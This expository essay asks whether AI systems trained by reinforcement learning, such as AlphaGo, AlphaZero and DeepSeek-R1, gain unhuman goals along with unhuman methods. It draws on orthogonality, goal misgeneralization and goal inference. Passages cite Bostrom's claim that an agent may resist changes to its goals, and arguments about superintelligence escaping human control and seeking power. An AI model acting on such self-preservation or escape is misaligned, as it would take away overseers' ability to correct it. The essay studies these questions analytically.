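# Unhuman methods and unhuman goals in AI: whether one implies the other

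## Two claims that are often run together

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol. Google estimated that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the program's move 37 in the second game. Programs of this kind learn by reinforcement learning, or training by trial, error and a numerical reward, and their play has contributed to two claims about AI in general. One is that reinforcement learning makes a system's methods unhuman, so that it solves problems in ways that competent people would not and may not be able to follow. The other is that it makes a system's motivations unhuman, so that the system pursues for their own sake things that no person would want. Writers often call both the methods and the motivations "alien".

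Arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the claim about motivations. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Carlsmith finds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rests on it. He reconstructs their first premise as the claim that current techniques will produce AIs motivated by a complex mix of strange drives that happened to lead to well-rewarded behaviour in training. Carlsmith is not sure this is right, but he thinks some version of it is quite plausible.

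Unhuman methods can serve a familiar goal. Training by reward led AlphaGo to play a move that no Go teacher would have taught, but the move served the goal of winning, which Lee shared. People can easily slip from the claim about methods to the claim about motivations because the same training also produces whatever goals the system has, if it has any, and they assume those goals must be as foreign as the move. The assumption seems natural because people who act oddly often do have an odd purpose. A man who walks three times round the block before entering his own house probably wants something besides getting home. Whether the inference is ever sound depends on how the training works and on what exactly in the system is supposed to be strange.

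### How reward shapes a policy

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, explains the field's vocabulary using board games. The position is the state, and a move is an action. The reward is a number that the environment returns. In chess or Go, it is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The policy, written π, is the system's rule for picking an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Unlike a supervised learning system, which studies examples labelled with the right answer (photographs marked "dog" or "cat", say), a reinforcement learner is not given the correct move. It learns from the experience it generates by acting, which includes sometimes trying an action that does not look best.

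Since the reward in these games comes only at the end, the value of a position *s* under a policy π is simply the result to expect from it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E[z \mid s, \pi], \qquad z \in \{+1, 0, -1\}$$

This is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Training makes the moves that lead to high values more likely. The expression has no term for what a strong human player would have done.

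Self-play also removes human examples from the training data. The system learns by playing copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced DeepMind's program AlphaZero, reports that the program reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go this way, starting with no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. If AlphaZero plays an opening that people also use, it does so because the opening won games in self-play.

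Developers train language models in much the same way on problems with checkable answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a model, R1-Zero, that it trained with one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning between prescribed tags. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm gave an answer with reward $r_i$ the score

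$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and shifted the policy towards answers with positive scores and away from those with negative ones. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and count only the reward for correctness, 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The score attaches to the answer as a whole. A textbook derivation, a lucky guess and a line of reasoning that no mathematician would recognise all get +1.73 if they end on the right number.

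This is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a rewarded result without evaluating the steps themselves. DeepSeek chose it deliberately, arguing that training on human demonstrations limits a model to the level of those demonstrations and keeps it from finding "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". Unhuman methods in language models were therefore partly a design aim before they were observed.

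Developers can reward reasoning steps instead of results. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using synthetic tasks in which a program could parse every step. This reduced reward hacking (earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose) and improved the fidelity of the reasoning. Most real problems do not come with steps that a program can parse, which is much of the appeal of rewarding results.

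A reward for results reinforces whatever works, so it does not push a system away from human methods either. Where the human method works best, training will strengthen it. How often that happens is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between Go and, say, accountancy.

The effect of reward on goals is more contentious. Plaat writes, as textbooks commonly do, that the agent's goal is to maximise reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects that this confuses the training procedure with what it produces. On his account, reward is a reinforcer. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the computations that recognised and moved the rubbish, and these need not involve any thought about reward. The reward also does not single out one goal. Suppose an agent earns reward only for reaching a certain place, which is always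 the only red object in sight. Training then selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching that place, because both habits earn the same reward.

Turner addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from sampled results without planning ahead in a model of the world. He suspects that the lesson applies more widely. AlphaZero does plan ahead, searching for positions of high value, and it seems fair to say that such a program aims at winning. Turner also says he had not analysed the case where reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, which is now the case people most want to know about.

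### What pretraining on human text adds

AlphaZero started from the rules of a game. A language model starts from an enormous quantity of human writing. In its first stage of training, pretraining, it predicts the next word of a text over and over, and for each word $x_t$ it incurs the penalty

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

which grows as the model assigns less probability to the word that actually came next. Here the human choice stands inside the formula. If the writer made a slip in arithmetic, the model does better by predicting the slip than by predicting the right sum. That is why pretraining pulls towards human patterns, bad ones included, and why a reward for correct results has no such pull.

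The pull affects concepts as well as phrasing. Carlsmith points out that a model has to learn what people mean by "honesty" or "helpfulness" early in its development to predict text that uses those words. By contrast, natural selection, a favourite comparison of Yudkowsky and Soares, could not direct human motivation at genetic fitness as such, because humans had no concept of genetic fitness until quite recently. Carlsmith grants that a model can understand honesty without being motivated by it. He claims only that a model is more likely to be motivated by a concept it already has than by one it lacks.

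After pretraining, companies train the model further on instructions, people's preferences between answers, and checkable problems. Some limits on how far this moves the model from its human starting point are explicit. DeepSeek's training objective includes a penalty for departing from a reference version of the model. But the penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and the company replaced the reference with the latest version every 400 steps in a run of 10,400, so the reference moved along with the model. The model's existing abilities also limit the change. Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as within a model's reach if any of 128 attempts solved it. By that measure, reinforcement learning extended the model's reach only where pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems lay at the edge of the model's competence.

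Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and computed the probability each model gave to the participant's actual response. This is the pretraining penalty applied to people's choices in experiments. In almost every direct comparison, pretrained models predicted the responses better than versions of the same models given further training. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. In Alibaba's Qwen models, however, the gap for instruction-following versions grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Reasoning tasks were among those with the widest gaps. Binz and colleagues plausibly suggest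 that people reason with heuristics and biases, which pretraining captures and training for correct answers then overwrites.

Further training need not have this effect. Centaur, which was further trained on human responses from such experiments, predicted people better than before on tasks it had not seen, by 0.28 standard deviations. The effect depends on the target of the training. These results also measure only behaviour. A model that stops committing a common fallacy becomes a worse model of people, but that alone is no reason to think its goals have changed.

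### Methods, concepts and goals

At least three things in a system can be unhuman. A method is the series of steps that leads from a problem to a result, such as the moves of a game or the lines of a proof. A concept is a category the system uses to represent the world. A goal is what the steps are for.

Methods and concepts are easy to confuse, since new concepts usually bring new methods with them. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of AlphaZero's chess, defines a concept as a unit of knowledge and tests for one by checking that it can be taught to another agent and then helps that agent with a task. For example, someone who has learned what a beak is can use it to pick out birds. The paper traces superhuman ability to sheer computing power, to new ways of reasoning over knowledge that people already have, or to knowledge that people lack.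 It groups the last two as "super-human knowledge". Separating them helps with the present question, because new reasoning over old knowledge is an unhuman method built from human concepts. A patient reader can work through it in familiar terms, but would have to learn new terms first to follow an unhuman concept.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, defines terminal goals as ends in themselves and instrumental goals as means to an end. As Schut and colleagues describe AlphaZero, its terminal goal is the same in every position, to win or at least draw, while its instrumental goals, such as capturing a particular piece or controlling part of the board, change with the position. An onlooker mostly sees the instrumental goals, so a program that gives up a piece for no visible gain can appear to have a peculiar terminal goal until the sacrifice turns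 out to help it win. The claim about unhuman motivations concerns terminal goals, and a peculiar instrumental goal is part of the program's method.

But the division can blur in training. Marklund and colleagues observe that reward functions often express both what people want for its own sake and what they believe will help them get it. A system trained on such a reward receives no label distinguishing the two.

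Carlsmith warns against concluding that an AI's motivations are alien because its behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics and circuits, since human behaviour does too. He adds that a difference between its circuits and ours is not enough to support that conclusion either. He would compare the high-level behaviour of the whole system with that of a more human-like alternative.

Method and goal can come in any combination, at least on paper:

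| | A goal that people have or intended | A goal that nobody intended, or that no person would have |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar method** | A person adds a column of figures to find the total. | A game-playing agent runs to the end of the level and ignores the coin that its designers wanted it to collect. |
| **Unhuman method** | A chess engine wins by moves that no grandmaster would consider. | A hypothetical superintelligence uses plans beyond human understanding to count grains of sand. |

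The coin-ignoring agent is a real system from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). It is a slightly imperfect fit for its cell, because running to the end of a level is an intelligible goal that many human players share. The goal is unintended but not unhuman, and a system can do harm with either kind of goal. The sand-counter is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal (his term for a terminal goal). The table has no axis for concepts, which could be familiar or strange in any cell except the first.

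People who worry that an AI is "alien" may be worrying about prediction, checking or values. Prediction is whether someone who knows how the system was trained can say beforehand what it will do in a new situation, either its next step or only the result it will reach. Checking is whether people can tell if a proof, program or plan that they could not have produced is sound, and how much help they need to do so. Values concern which ends the system follows when its ends and ours would lead to different actions and nobody is there to correct it.

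## Conceptual arguments: what strange behaviour can tell us about goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known argument that a system's abilities do not determine its goals. If they did, an unhuman method would be strong evidence of an unhuman goal. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent can use that skill to pursue any goal, so getting better at planning does not change its goal.

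Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motivations, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible. Bostrom separately guesses that a machine that cares only about the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values.

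David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a system could learn every fact, including moral facts, and still want only to count sand. Bostrom uses Hume's view as support but does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and planning ability is what matters for predicting what he will do.

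The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of skill. If so, a move that no person could have found does not prove that the system has a goal no person has, or that its goals are decent. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so it cannot settle how skill and goals go together in the systems people build. Similarly, a person of any height could in principle have almost any weight, but a tall stranger is still probably heavier than a short one.

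Bostrom gave three ways to predict the goals of a superintelligence. The first is design. If the makers can reliably give a system the goal they choose, anyone who knows the makers can predict something about its behaviour before it exists. The second is inheritance. A digital copy of a particular human brain might keep that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them. The third is convergent instrumental reasons. Staying in operation, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources help with so many final goals that we can expect most intelligent agents to pursue them. None of these predictions depends on how strange the system's methods look. Pretraining on human text loosely resembles inheritance, though Bostrom had brain emulations in mind.

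Philosophers still dispute the convergence claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds that nobody has yet given a satisfactory general formalisation of the idea that power is a convergent goal, or a formal argument for it. Even where the idea holds, Bostrom expects it to predict only an agent's sub-goals, which a superintelligence might pursue through plans that would never occur to us.

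### Whether good reasoning brings good goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the word "intelligence" changes meaning partway through the usual argument for catastrophe. They reconstruct that argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Häggström (2021) disputes their conclusion but agrees that their reconstruction captures an important part of how many researchers think.

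Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but each under a different notion of intelligence. They argue that a system would need general intelligence like ours, but more of it, to escape control, and that such a system could also reflect on its goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing and stop, and a mind that exceeds us in nearly every domain should be able to do the same. If the system is only skilled at finding means to a given end, the second premise holds, but then they ask how a superhuman chess program, for example, could act outside its game and become dangerous.

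In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals and counts moral reasoning as part of intelligence. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no desire to act on them. If its goal were to make paperclips, it might also be able to reconsider that goal, but doing so would probably lead to fewer paperclips and so would be a bad idea by the goal's own standard.

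People do revise their goals, so Dung has to explain why a machine would not. He suggests that our truly final goals are drives such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise, or that humans and AI systems may simply differ in this respect. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another, which helps to locate the difference. An agent with a single goal would never have this reason to reflect, whereas a system with the complicated mix of drives that Yudkowsky and Soares expect would have it constantly. But it would be weighing one strange drive against another, which would not necessarily lead it to human values.

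Dung also answers an argument that Häggström set out in 2018. The argument assumes that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that an intelligent enough mind can know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without feeling some motivation to do it (moral internalism). Together, these premises seem to imply that a superintelligence would want to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. Dung replies that internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine declares that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, an internalist will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but internalism doesn't rule out the killing.

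On Dung's account, proof that a system cannot acquire certain abilities without certain goals would overturn the orthogonality thesis. He thinks current training suggests otherwise, since developers can train a system to do very well on almost any reward, even a video game score. This treats the reward as the system's goal in a thin sense that only describes patterns in behaviour. Turner's warning about confusing reward with what a trained system aims at would apply if "goal" meant anything more than that. Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce the broad competence of a superintelligence.

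Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, claims that the kind of dependence Dung asks for exists. An intelligence without values to pick out what is relevant would face what he calls the frame problem, an explosion of possibilities that no physical computer could search. He argues that language models avoid this problem because they absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore does not apply to them. His argument shows at most that a capable system needs a good sense of what matters to people, as a confidence trickster does. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes only that language models' moral understanding makes them much less prone to exploit unfortunate wording in the goals people give them. That is a good reason to worry less about machines taking instructions too literally, but it leaves open what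 a system that understands us perfectly well would pursue.

### Predicting the result without the steps

Even if methods do not reveal goals, knowing a system's goal can help us predict its behaviour when we don't know its method. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. In the physical stance, one traces the energy through its circuits. In the design stance, one follows its program and assumes that every part works. Both were already hopeless in practice for the best programs of 1971. An opponent did better to take the intentional stance and assume that the machine would choose the most rational move, given its goals and information. This stance requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer gives good predictions, not that the computer really has them.

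Dennett knew that such predictions were precarious. The observer may be wrong about the machine's goals or information, or there may be no single best move. The observer may also play worse than the machine. Yudkowsky later made this last difficulty into a principle he named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

The page *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, uses IBM's chess program Deep Blue as its example. If you could always predict where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. So anyone who writes a program that plays better than they do loses the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help. A reader objected on the page that a person could work through all the calculations on paper. That is true in theory, but it would take longer than a human lifetime. The principle does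 not apply to domains so simple that we already know perfect play, such as noughts and crosses.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes the state of mind that results. Deep Blue's programmers could not say which move it would make, but they knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves. An invented example shows how far apart the two predictions can be. Suppose that an observer has a 0.4 chance of guessing each move of an engine, independently of the others, and that the engine makes 40 moves in a game. The probability of guessing all of them is

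$$0.4^{40} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-16}$$

or about 1 in 10 to the 16th. The same observer, watching the engine play a weak amateur, can be 99% sure that the engine will win. The two figures are compatible because an enormous number of different games end in a win for the engine, and the 99% covers all of them.

An observer's confidence in the result rests on more than their predictions of the moves, as a thought experiment on Arbital illustrates. Take the probabilities that the observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves at each turn, and build a player called RandomBlue that draws its moves at random from them. In any given position, the observer assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, yet would bet on Deep Blue and against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it has probably found something better than the observer had seen, and its prospects have improved,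 whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A strange move is therefore evidence of strength when the player is strong and its goal is fixed.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an earlier essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can predict that they will arrive, even though he cannot predict a single turn. Dennett made a similar point about human affairs in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*. A Martian who charted every physical path but had no notion of beliefs and desires would marvel that an Earthling's forecast came true after so many twists.

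The thing being predicted doesn't need much intelligence for this to work. A reader who commented on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that anyone can predict the temperature of a room whose thermostat is set to 20°C. Predicting when the heating will come on is harder, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

To predict that he will catch his flight, Yudkowsky needs to know that his friend wants him to catch it, and that the friend plans well enough and knows the city well enough to get him there. In general, the observer has to know the agent's goal, and the agent has to be competent in the situation at hand. Competence can fail unexpectedly, as when the superhuman Go program KataGo lost to opponents who exploited a flaw in its play. When both conditions hold, the observer can still predict the outcome of an unhuman method without being able to predict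 its steps.

In chess, the rules specify the goal. Dennett thought we could use natural selection to infer the goals even of creatures on a distant planet, because once we knew what helped and endangered them, we could estimate what they would want. The dispute about AI risk concerns systems whose goals we can't learn in either way. Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goal from the consequences of its past actions. If a short description fits those consequences, what it describes may be the agent's goal.

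### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little the record proves by itself. Their subject is a machine that tries to learn what a person wants by watching the person, but the mathematics is the same when a person watches a machine. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which gives each action in each state a number, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy:

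$$p(R) = \pi$$

The reward function corresponds to the agent's goal, and the planner corresponds roughly to its method, including its biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer the other two from it.

Suppose that an agent always chooses A over B. At least three pairs of planner and reward explain this:

| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
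| Rational: takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 | A |
| Anti-rational: takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | A |
| Hard-wired: takes A whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | A |

Suppose an agent chooses A over B. It could be a rational agent that likes A, an anti-rational agent that likes B and reliably defeats itself, or a hard-wired agent that likes neither. More observation would not show which, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the agent's entire policy, including what it would do in situations that have not come up. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy.

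An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, since perverse agents sound more complicated than sensible ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Any pair that explains the policy already contains enough information to generate it, by applying the planner to the reward. From the policy, a few short operations then produce each of the odd pairs. For the rational one, assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and take the highest reward. So for every pair (*p*, *R*) that fits the behaviour,

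$$K(\text{odd pair}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where *c* is a small constant. No explanation, the true one included, can be simpler than the odd ones by more than *c*. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the true pair is probably more complex than the odd ones, because it must include details of the agent's biases that the policy does not determine. One of their examples is anchoring, the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay, which seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this claim as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments, and the size of the constant depends on the programming language. Simplicity fails to exclude the odd pairs even without the conjecture, so the observer's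 problem remains.

A strange act may come from an unhuman planner with a familiar goal or from a familiar planner with an unhuman goal, and we cannot tell which from behaviour alone. When a chess program makes a puzzling sacrifice, people assume that it is trying to win rather than trying to lose pieces, but they do not infer this from the moves alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about how people understand one another. They argue that people read each other's aims fairly well because they share "normative assumptions" about which aims are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. One such assumption, common in machine learning, is that an agent picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If an agent values the option it likes at 1 and the other at 0, each choice of A is *e* times as likely if it likes A as if it likes B, and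 ten choices of A in a row are about 22,000 times as likely. This inference depends heavily on the assumption, which misleads when mistakes are systematic. For example, a diner who always orders the first dish on the menu would appear to have a strong preference for that dish, even if they chose it only because it was listed first.

Knowing how an agent was trained can also help us infer its goals. A Go program is rewarded only for winning, so a goal of sacrificing stones for its own sake would need a separate explanation. This evidence is weaker for language models, because their training combines many rewards and, as Turner's example of the red object shows, even a single reward can fit several goals.

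An observer might also infer an AI's goals from its internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, whose two kings give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he is betting as though he has them. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, her code could show which goal she had, by showing whether she estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when that chance was above or below one half.

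People infer goals from behaviour partly by relying on assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like. These assumptions fit human planners, with human habits and blunders, so they are less reliable when a system plans as no person would. Although an unhuman method does not indicate an unhuman goal, it therefore removes some of the evidence that would have ruled one out.

### How a method could affect a goal

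The discussion so far has treated method and goal as separate parts of an agent. But a method might be relevant to goals in at least three ways. It might break an unwritten limit on how the goal may be pursued, turn sub-goals into ends, or change the concepts in which the goal is expressed.

Human values include limits on how goals may be achieved, most of them unspoken. King Midas wanted gold, but he also wanted to eat and to hug his family, which he didn't mention in his wish. Heylighen uses the story to explain why no simple measure of success captures what people want. He follows the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who saw achieving a goal as keeping many connected variables within tolerable limits.

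People can usually leave most of the limits on a goal unstated without much harm, because they look for solutions in the same places. A manager told to cut the costs of a hospital ward will look at suppliers and staffing. Turning away the patients who are most expensive to treat would also cut costs, and her instructions may not forbid it, but she will either never think of it or dismiss it at once. A search that lacked her habits and scored plans only by cost would rank this one near the top. The written goal would be the same, but the unhuman method would violate a value that nobody wrote down.

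Board games cannot test for this, because the rules settle which moves are allowed and nothing else of value is at stake. For language models, the reply from Heylighen and from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* is somewhat persuasive. A model trained on what people say about hospitals will have learned that people do not want the sickest patients sent away. But an unhuman method is useful because it finds plans that people do not think of, and human text gives less guidance about those because people have written less about them.

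Means can also turn into ends. Heylighen borrows the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector", an inner mechanism that stands in for natural selection. For example, an animal spits out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter, before the poison can kill it. The animal need not know about poison, and it avoids the taste for its own sake. People do something similar knowingly. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't much care for children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

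If training turns AI systems' sub-goals into ends, their methods will help to shape their goals. A system that solves problems in an unhuman way has unhuman sub-goals, and those that regularly lead to reward may become ends. For example, a chess program that wins by leaving its opponents with few legal moves might come to value this for its own sake. Its games would look the same as before until it reached a position where it had to choose between restricting the opponent and winning.

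Bostrom argues that an agent might resist changes to its goals because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. But this applies to an agent that already has settled goals and some control over its own development, so it does not protect goals that training is still forming. Heylighen doubts that language models have drives of their own, because organisms acquired theirs by having to keep themselves alive, while a model takes its goals from the user's prompt. His account explains well where animal drives come from, but it does not show that training by reward could never produce a drive another way, and only experiments on trained systems can decide that.

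The remaining connection between unhuman methods and unhuman goals is through the system's concepts. A goal such as "protect the dog" depends on what the system counts as a dog, and a machine's category can match ours in ordinary use but differ elsewhere. Images known as adversarial examples show this. An image classifier may label everyday photographs about as well as people do, but researchers can change a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice and cause the classifier to give it a different label with high confidence. Testing the classifier only on everyday photographs would not reveal this difference.

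A household robot might use such a category for dogs when its goal is to keep dogs off the sofa. With ordinary dogs, it does what the family wants. But it will also put a patterned cushion out in the garden if the cushion falls inside its category, and it will leave a dog on the sofa if a knitted jumper puts the dog outside that category. The robot plans competently and its goal is worded the same way in English, but on inputs unlike its training data, the goal becomes one that no person would have.

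The problem gets worse when the system searches for whatever best fits its category, because the search may lead directly to cases where its category differs from ours. Heylighen retells Yudkowsky's example of a machine that is told to maximise happiness, measures it by counting smiling faces, and ends up filling the universe with tiny smileys. Learning more may not fix this. Bostrom notes that an agent whose picture of the world changes may have to translate its goal into the new terms, and the translation can go wrong.

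Adversarial images are only an illustration, because a classifier has no goals and the images that fool it are usually made by someone trying to fool it. Carlsmith also uses image classifiers to discuss how human-like an AI's motivations need to be. Human concepts, too, can fail to give clear answers in unfamiliar cases, and Heylighen points out that people disagree about whether junk food or abortion counts as harm. But people can usually tell that these are hard cases, whereas a classifier can be highly confident when it is wrong about an altered photograph.

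A mismatch of concepts would also mislead anyone who tried to settle the question by looking inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading Alice's code helps only if variables with names like "board" mean what they seem to mean. An inspector who found the label "dog" in the robot's code would know the word for its goal but would still have to find out which things the robot counts as dogs.

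## Game engines: strange moves towards a fixed goal

The rules of Go and chess define winning, and developers train engines on the result of the game. Observers therefore know the purpose of an engine's move even when the move baffles them, which is seldom true of other AI systems. The remaining questions are whether people can predict such play, check it and learn from it.

### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played black in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. Near the end of the first hour, it played a shoulder hit against a lone white stone in a largely open area on the right side of the board. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players usually make this move on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Pressing from that far from the edge lets the opponent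 claim a wide strip of territory along it, which players had long thought too generous.

In *What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor recalls that the commentators first suspected a misclick, then admitted that they did not understand the move, then said it was known to be bad, and ended up intrigued. Their rules of thumb had stopped working, and nobody stronger was there to correct them. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had spent five months playing against AlphaGo, saw in about ten seconds how the stone worked with the black stones already on the board.

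According to the American Go E-Journal, DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis said that AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning was high from the midway point, when professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead. Lee resigned when Black led by a few points, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016), and said afterwards that he had never felt he was leading.

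The estimate that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move presumably came from AlphaGo's policy network, which gives every legal move a probability. Google DeepMind describes AlphaGo as two neural networks joined to a search. The policy network proposes moves, and the value network predicts the winner. The developers first showed the program thousands of expert games, and only then had it play against versions of itself. Chris Maddison, a member of the team, told the writer Haikara that the policy network learned to mimic the preferences of human experts. AlphaGo can still choose a move with a low probability if the search finds that it leads to positions with a high predicted chance of winning.

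Google gave the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee played himself and which led to his only win of the match. So rarity alone does not make a move unhuman. Move 37 was different because the best players present could not say whether it was good, even after seeing it.

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a separate, later program that learned by self-play, would have made one exchange of stones first and then played the same move 37. This suggests that the move was good and not a quirk of AlphaGo, although engines with similar training can share mistakes.

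### Points given away

AlphaGo also made moves that looked lazy. Younggil An, a professional, called its move 80 in the first game "slack". Kierulf, in *Four More Games*, wondered whether he could trust that verdict, since the program might already have calculated that it was winning and been removing the opponent's latent chances in that area to reduce the risk of losing. Irpan (2016) describes an endgame move that gave up free points, which many commentators called a mistake. He read it as consolidation, with AlphaGo accepting a small, certain loss of points to avoid a fight in which it might have lost more.

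The viewers were counting points. Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, explains that AlphaGo optimised its chance of winning and not its margin of victory. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that the program is ahead and has two moves available. The quiet one wins by 2 points with probability 0.98 and otherwise loses by 1. The greedy one wins by 15 points with probability 0.90 and otherwise loses by 10. The average margins are

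$$0.98 \times 2 - 0.02 \times 1 = 1.94 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.90 \times 15 - 0.10 \times 10 = 12.5$$

so a player who wants points takes the greedy move. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, whatever the margin, the quiet move is worth 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 and the greedy one 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. AlphaGo plays the quiet move, and a commentator sees it throw away more than ten points.

AlphaGo's value network, as Google DeepMind describes it, predicts only the winner, so the program had no estimate of the margin to break ties between moves with the same probability of winning. A contributor to *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a thread on a Go forum, presumed, however, that the program could calculate both the probability of winning and the expected margin for each move.

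The same objective at least partly explains why AlphaGo played the opposite kind of odd move when it fell behind. In the fourth game, after Lee's move 78, it played moves that made no sense. Kierulf picks out moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily refute and that either lost points or spoiled later opportunities. A loss by half a point and a loss by 50 both score −1, so once every move almost certainly loses, a sound move's expected score is hardly better than a bad one's.

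AlphaZero's chess has similar oddities. Schut and colleagues point out that its training did not penalise long games, and it sometimes chooses a slow strategic win where grandmasters would simplify the position to finish quickly. It also learned by playing against itself, an equal opponent that made the same calculations, so it looks for the best move against perfect play. A person in a drawn position may instead complicate the game in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake.

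None of this depends on a superhuman way of finding moves. A program with AlphaGo's networks and search, but trained to maximize its winning margin, would have taken the free points. Human players also want to win, and half a point is enough for them too. But they cannot estimate their chances to the nearest percent, so they treat a large lead as insurance and expect a good player to build one. The viewers were slightly wrong about the program's goal. The moves alone would have fitted either the goal they assumed or the real one, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result on planners and rewards would suggest, and choosing between them required knowing the training objective.

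### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Fan Hui made sense of an engine's strange move in ten seconds, which suggests that strong players can follow such moves. Schut and colleagues tested this by extracting ideas from AlphaZero's network and trying to teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

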